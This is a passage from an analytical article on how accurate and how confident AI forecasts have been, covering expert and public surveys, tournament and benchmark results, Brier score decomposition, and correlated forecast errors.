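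Many participants may have already heard the other group's main arguments. If so, hearing them again gave them no reason to change their minds. Selection may also have contributed to the gap. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely than others to make a career of preventing it, and a tournament about existential risk probably attracted such people. The 3% may therefore be higher than a typical AI researcher's estimate would have been in 2022, and a higher estimate for an unlikely event is also a less confident one.

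### Forecasts about digital minds

Expertise is harder to define when a question spans several fields. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience, which they call digital minds. They counted only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, and included brain simulations as well as AI systems.

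Participants gave a 73% chance that someone will eventually create a digital mind, and just 12% of them put the chance below 50%. Since most people were on the same side, 73% is a fair indication of how extreme a typical answer was. The medians by date were:

| Digital minds exist by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The figure for 2050 has the problem described earlier. Only the individual answers would show whether every participant answered 50%, or half answered 10% and half 90%.

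These people had thought much more about digital minds than the AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues, but they don't seem to have been surer. Their median for 2100 was 65%, compared with 70% among the AI researchers and 60% among the US public. They were probably less sure that such a system will ever exist. The AI researchers' median chance that it never will was 10%, which implies a 90% chance that it will, well above the 73% in this survey. The two surveys defined the systems differently, and the requirement for human-like welfare would lower the later survey's estimates. But Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds especially likely or important, which should raise them.

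The participants had several types of expertise, and some of the groups were very small:

| Type of expertise | Participants |
|---|---|
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 20 |
| Digital minds | 18 |
| AI research and policy | 18 |
| Professional forecasting | 7 |
| No specific expertise | 4 |

With so few people, a comparison between groups can only detect very large differences. If the seven forecasters were a random sample of all professional forecasters, the range from their second-lowest to their second-highest answer would have only an 87.5% chance of containing the profession's true median. A higher chance would require the full range from the lowest answer to the highest. For a random sample of 18 people, the range from the fifth-lowest to the fifth-highest answer would contain the true median about 97% of the time, but it could still cover most of the scale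 if the group is divided. The four people without specific expertise are too few to represent non-experts, and Caviola and Saad note that even they showed a strong understanding of the subject.

In the survey, 89% of participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence. This figure is the share of people who held this view, not a probability that any of them gave, so it does not show how confident they were. Caviola and Saad suggest that participants may have been fairly sure that general intelligence would come soon and much less sure when digital minds would, which is different from being sure that digital minds must come later.

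### Anthropic's staff and the US public

Readers could make the same mistake with a much larger survey. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with employees of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

The large gap between 91% and 39% doesn't show that the employees were more confident than the public. The percentages could be the same if every employee who expected the discovery thought it 55% likely, while every US adult was 99% sure either that it would happen or that it wouldn't. In that case, the public would be far more confident.

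The shares don't show which group gave the event the higher average probability. Suppose people say they expect something when they think it more likely than not. Then the 91% of staff who expected the discovery could have given it any probability from just over 50% to 100%, and the other 9% anything from 0 to 50%, so the staff average could be anywhere from about 46% to 96%. The same reasoning gives a range of about 20% to 70% for US adults, which overlaps with the staff range. The staff very likely did think the discovery more probable, since they also expected more from AI on other questions, but the size of the difference in probability is unknown.

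The survey's treatment of unsure people makes confidence even harder to compare. Park (2026) explains in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, that the public could answer "don't know" and that 12% to 21% did so, depending on the question. The researchers left these answers out of their percentages. If they had included them for the question about a Nobel-level discovery, the share of all US adults expecting one would have been between about 31% and 34%. The staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. Their rate of unsure answers therefore can't be compared with the public's, a comparison that showed a difference between experts and the public in Pew's surveys.

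In September 2026, a month after the first survey, the polling company Morning Consult asked a new sample of US adults the same question, and the share who expected the discovery had risen from 39% to 44%. This could mean that many people were close to the threshold and crossed it after a small change of mind, or that a few people changed their minds completely.

### Employment, selection and expertise

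Sacher and colleagues chose Anthropic's staff because they build and use advanced AI every day. Some of them are certainly AI experts, but the 1,334 employees who answered came from every department, so the sample presumably included people in finance, law and recruitment. Anthropic's employees have a view of the technology that outsiders lack, but they don't necessarily know how to forecast scientific discoveries.

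Factors other than knowledge could also affect Anthropic employees' forecasts. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to AI companies. Once there, they work among colleagues who mostly agree with them, and they have an interest in the company's success. All of this would raise the share who expect a Nobel-level discovery, and constant agreement might also make them more confident in that forecast.

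The survey contains some evidence that direct experience plays a part. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff. The groups had similar views of what AI could already do, and in both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work expected higher unemployment. According to Park, the researchers conclude that the groups probably differ in their experiences of AI rather than in their theories of the labor market.

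That is plausible, but experience in one unusual workplace may be a poor guide to others. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work, while only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. Both forecasts could be right, because the two groups do different jobs. The question about a Nobel-level discovery is a fairer comparison in this respect, because everyone was forecasting the same event.

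Researchers could separate knowledge from selection by surveying people when they accept a job at an AI company and again a year later. If new employees already gave much higher probabilities than other people with similar training, selection would explain much of the gap. Changes over the following year would reflect what they learned and any influence from their colleagues. Comparing them with AI researchers at universities would help to distinguish learning from colleagues' influence. The surveys would measure confidence only if researchers asked each person for a probability.

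## AI forecasts checked against outcomes

Interval widths, stated probabilities and self-ratings show how confident people are in a forecast. Comparing forecasts with outcomes helps show whether that confidence reflected knowledge or overprecision. Enough AI forecasts made since 2021 have resolved for this comparison to begin, although nearly all covered only a few years.

### Splitting the Brier score

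The Brier score, the squared distance between a stated probability and the outcome, rewards two different abilities. One is calibration. The other is resolution, the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't. To separate them, a researcher sorts the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. In group k, n_k is the number of forecasts, p_k is the stated probability and o_k is the share of the events that happened. If there are N forecasts in all, and o is the share of all the events that happened, the average Brier score is

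(1/N) Σ n_k(p_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term is the calibration error. The second is resolution, which is subtracted because it improves a forecast and lower scores are better. The third depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who forecast them.

Suppose Anna and Ben forecast the same twenty events, and ten of them happen. Anna gives ten events a 90% chance, and seven of those happen. She gives the other ten a 10% chance, and three of those happen. Ben gives every event a 50% chance.

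| | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Anna, if she had said 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Anna and Ben get the same score. Anna's knowledge of these events improves her score by 0.04, but her overconfidence worsens it by the same amount. Two groups with the same average score can therefore differ greatly in both knowledge and confidence.

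### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025) scored forecasts that 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. These covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public averaged 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

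Individually, neither experts nor superforecasters beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

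On AI, both groups expected too little. Four of the questions asked about scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The groups had given these probabilities to what happened:

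| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On all four questions, the superforecasters were more confident than the experts and further from the actual outcome. If each row is treated as a yes-or-no event, the experts have an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

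Those scores make the superforecasters' habits look worse than they are. If one person gives an event a 2.3% chance and another gives it 8.6%, the lower forecast has the better expected Brier score whenever the true chance is below the midpoint, about 5.5%. Because dramatic change is rare, a forecaster who gives it very low probabilities does well on most questions and badly on the few where it happens. This may explain why the superforecasters matched the experts overall but trailed them on AI.

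The experts' better results on AI may not have come entirely from knowing more about it. On the climate questions, experts did worse than superforecasters. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, but perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about the technology they study.

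Participants' accuracy on near-term questions did not show whose views on long-term risks to believe, which the organizers had also hoped to learn. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100, none statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not systematically more or less worried than the rest. The results therefore do not resolve the disagreement over whether AI has a 3% or a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction, or show which group is too confident about it.

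### Steinhardt's contest

An earlier contest gives a clearer view of ranges. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. About 60 to 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They were practiced forecasters and not, for the most part, AI researchers. The first results came in a year later:

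| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |

If the four results had been independent and the ranges well calibrated, there would have been about a 5% chance of two or more misses. The MATH result was in the far tail of the forecast. But the 50.3% score came out on the day the question closed, so the forecasters would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier.

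Hypermind limited how wide a range forecasters could enter on some questions, which may have made them seem surer than they were. The limit can't explain everything. Steinhardt had also hired a group of forecasters with a good record who worked without one, and the MATH score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt, an AI expert, did not record numerical forecasts of his own in 2021, but he wrote then that the crowd's forecast for the MATH benchmark surprised him. The crowd expected a score of about 52% by 2025, which was faster progress than he had expected. He suspected that the typical AI researcher would have been further off than he was, but this was a guess based on conversations, because no one had recorded those researchers' forecasts.

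In July 2022 Steinhardt recorded forecasts for June 2023 on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, both well within his range. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, did about as well. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far outside their range for the second year running, even though they had an extra month of information. Two results are too few to show that Steinhardt was well calibrated, but they do show that an expert who had just seen a large surprise, and who worked out his forecast on paper, could do much better than his earlier hunches.

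Steinhardt also compared the ranges AI experts and superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament for 2024 performance on MATH and MMLU. The experts' median was closer to their 95th percentile than the superforecasters' was, so the experts were more confident about the upper end. On MATH, the experts' median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. Some of that narrowness comes from the scale, which leaves only 20 points above a median of 80%. Steinhardt's own median was nearly the same, 80.7%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%. He thought the difference came from practice, since most people new to forecasting underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be.

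Experts can therefore give narrower ranges than superforecasters and still find the outcome less surprising, if their ranges are centered closer to it. This happened on both benchmarks.

### A Millennium Prize problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven mathematical problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered between August 18 and September 15, 2025.

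On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code and reports that two organizations that work on computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day. OpenAI had already announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids and, like the Riemann hypothesis, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (September 2026) calls that announcement a milestone and notes that mathematicians and AI models worked on the solution together.

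The table shows the experts' forecasts and the Brier score the median forecast would get, depending on whether an AI-assisted solution counts by each date.

| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Score if it counts | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

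Murphy and colleagues report that superforecasters and the public gave largely similar probabilities for all three dates. For 2030, the median superforecaster answered 20.5%, almost the same as the median expert's answer. All three groups were fairly confident that AI would not do this by 2027, but AI did it within 15 months of the survey. Even the expert at the 90th percentile had given only a 44.5% probability that AI would do it by 2027.

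Whether these forecasts will score as badly as they look depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute. The panel's question resolves based on credible reports from the institute that a solution exists, and on a vote by five mathematicians on whether AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) set three conditions for considering a solution: it must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains these conditions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. For the one prize awarded so far, the whole process took more than seven years.

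AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute will not pay until mathematicians understand the proof, however thoroughly computers have checked it. The institute cannot award a prize for it before late 2028. The panel's 2027 question requires a reported solution rather than a prize, so it could still resolve either way.

Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% was a confident forecast about the institute's two-year rule and hardly about AI. Some of the panel's experts had also noticed the rule and thought it made the early dates nearly impossible. Others expected AI to fail at the mathematics. One of these, a mathematician, wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this sort of creative work "at all". That may have been true of the 2025 models, but it was a poor guide to the 2026 models. The median of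 10% combines forecasts from both groups, and only the confidence about AI has turned out to be misplaced.

The question is a weak test of the confidence gap because the groups gave nearly the same answers, so no outcome could make one group much more accurate than another.

### Benchmarks and task length

The panel's benchmark forecasts distinguish the groups more clearly. FrontierMath is a set of math problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the problems in the three easier tiers by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved about 50% of them in March 2026, so the public's forecast came true more than four years early. The experts' forecast could still turn out to be too high or too low.

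Murphy and colleagues also asked for forecasts of the best proprietary model's average score on four sets of problems, two from FrontierMath and the other two on software engineering and abstract puzzles. The baseline average, from September 2025, was 30%.

| By the end of | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 35% | 31% |
| 2027 | 50% | 40% |
| 2030 | 70% | 48% |

The scores that OpenAI published for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 average about 47%. The experts' median forecast, looking only a few months ahead, was 12 points too low, and the public's was 16 points too low. The model had nearly reached the experts' median forecast for 2027 and the public's for 2030. The medians don't show whether people's ranges included a score this high.

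The third measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how many hours they take a skilled person. When the panel's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Since the record can't fall, the public's median was already too low with more than seven months left in the year, and the medians of experts and superforecasters were only about 20 minutes above the new record.

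In all three comparisons, the public expected the least progress and was the furthest off. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on task length and the benchmark averages. The gap between them in the 2022 tournament had nearly disappeared.

Superforecasters may have learned from their past errors. Panel members forecast twice, nine months apart, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 9 of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Superforecasters started lower than experts and ended closer to them, so some of their larger increase is catching up. On a few questions, they now expect faster progress than experts do. For example, they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for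 experts and 2037 for the public.

Superforecasters also gave the earliest date for AI to beat their accuracy on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting. Their date was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many who gave early dates doubted that such a win would mean much. The test compares many AI systems with a fixed human score from 2024, and one respondent noted that with enough attempts, one of them will beat it by chance. An early date therefore doesn't necessarily show a high opinion of AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument is sound.

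### A speed-up that turned out to be a slowdown

Forecasters sometimes expect too much of AI. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI tools. It asked economists, AI experts and the programmers themselves to predict how much the tools would change the time a task took.

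| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| AI experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The AI experts expected tasks to take 38% less time with AI, but they took 19% more (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39% more), nearly twice as long as the experts had forecast. Knowing how AI works gave them no visible advantage over economists. The programmers' forecasts were the closest, perhaps because they knew their own projects, but even after doing the work they believed that AI had saved them time.

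METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported early results in February 2026. Programmers who had been in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The experts' forecast might well be about right for later tools, but it was about the tools of early 2025, and the first trial found that programmers were slower with those.

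This result is harder to explain by a general habit of underestimating AI, because people who had learned from MATH and MMLU to expect more from AI would have done worse here. Benchmark scores and the time a programmer saves are different quantities, so being right about one doesn't justify confidence about the other.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

The longest record of AI forecasts consists of predicted dates for human-level AI. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 such predictions, some decades old. More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they made their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. If so, expertise had not visibly improved people's ability to date human-level AI, and any extra confidence the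 experts felt was unjustified.

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found that the comparison with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert. The comparison could therefore count non-experts who relied on an expert's opinion as experts, and experts who argued from a model as non-experts. People still cite the finding, but it doesn't show whether the two groups predicted different dates.

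Even with the correct column, the comparison would have shown when people expected human-level AI, not how sure they were, because most of them named a single date. The failed predictions are more useful, since anyone who confidently gave a year before 2012 was wrong, whatever their expertise.

### Why a dozen misses may count as two or three

Most errors in forecasts of AI capabilities since 2021 have the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. Counting each missed benchmark as a separate failure therefore greatly overstates the evidence against the forecasters.

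Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 90% intervals for ten benchmark results. If the results are independent, all ten will fall outside their intervals about once in ten billion tries. If a single trend decides all ten, so that they fall inside or outside together, all ten will fall outside one time in ten. Ten misses would be overwhelming evidence of overprecision in the first case but only mild evidence in the second.

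Real results are somewhere in between. If n results all have the same correlation r with each other, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent results. With 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.9. Adding 80 more benchmarks would bring it to just under 2.

The same problem affects comparisons between experts and superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, multiplying each group's probabilities for the four AI outcomes gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters. If the questions were independent, the results favor the experts' view by about 65 to 1. If the four outcomes were effectively one event, the ratio should be closer to that for a typical single question, which is less than 3 to 1. If AI progress had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters would probably have been more accurate on all four questions, and that would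 have been equally weak evidence of good judgment.

Asking more people doesn't add independent evidence either, because everyone in a survey is forecasting the same outcome. That evidence has to come from other years and from quantities that depend on different causes, such as electricity use, employment and regulation. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. It includes questions about labor force participation in rich countries, US spending on computer research, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that last event a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.
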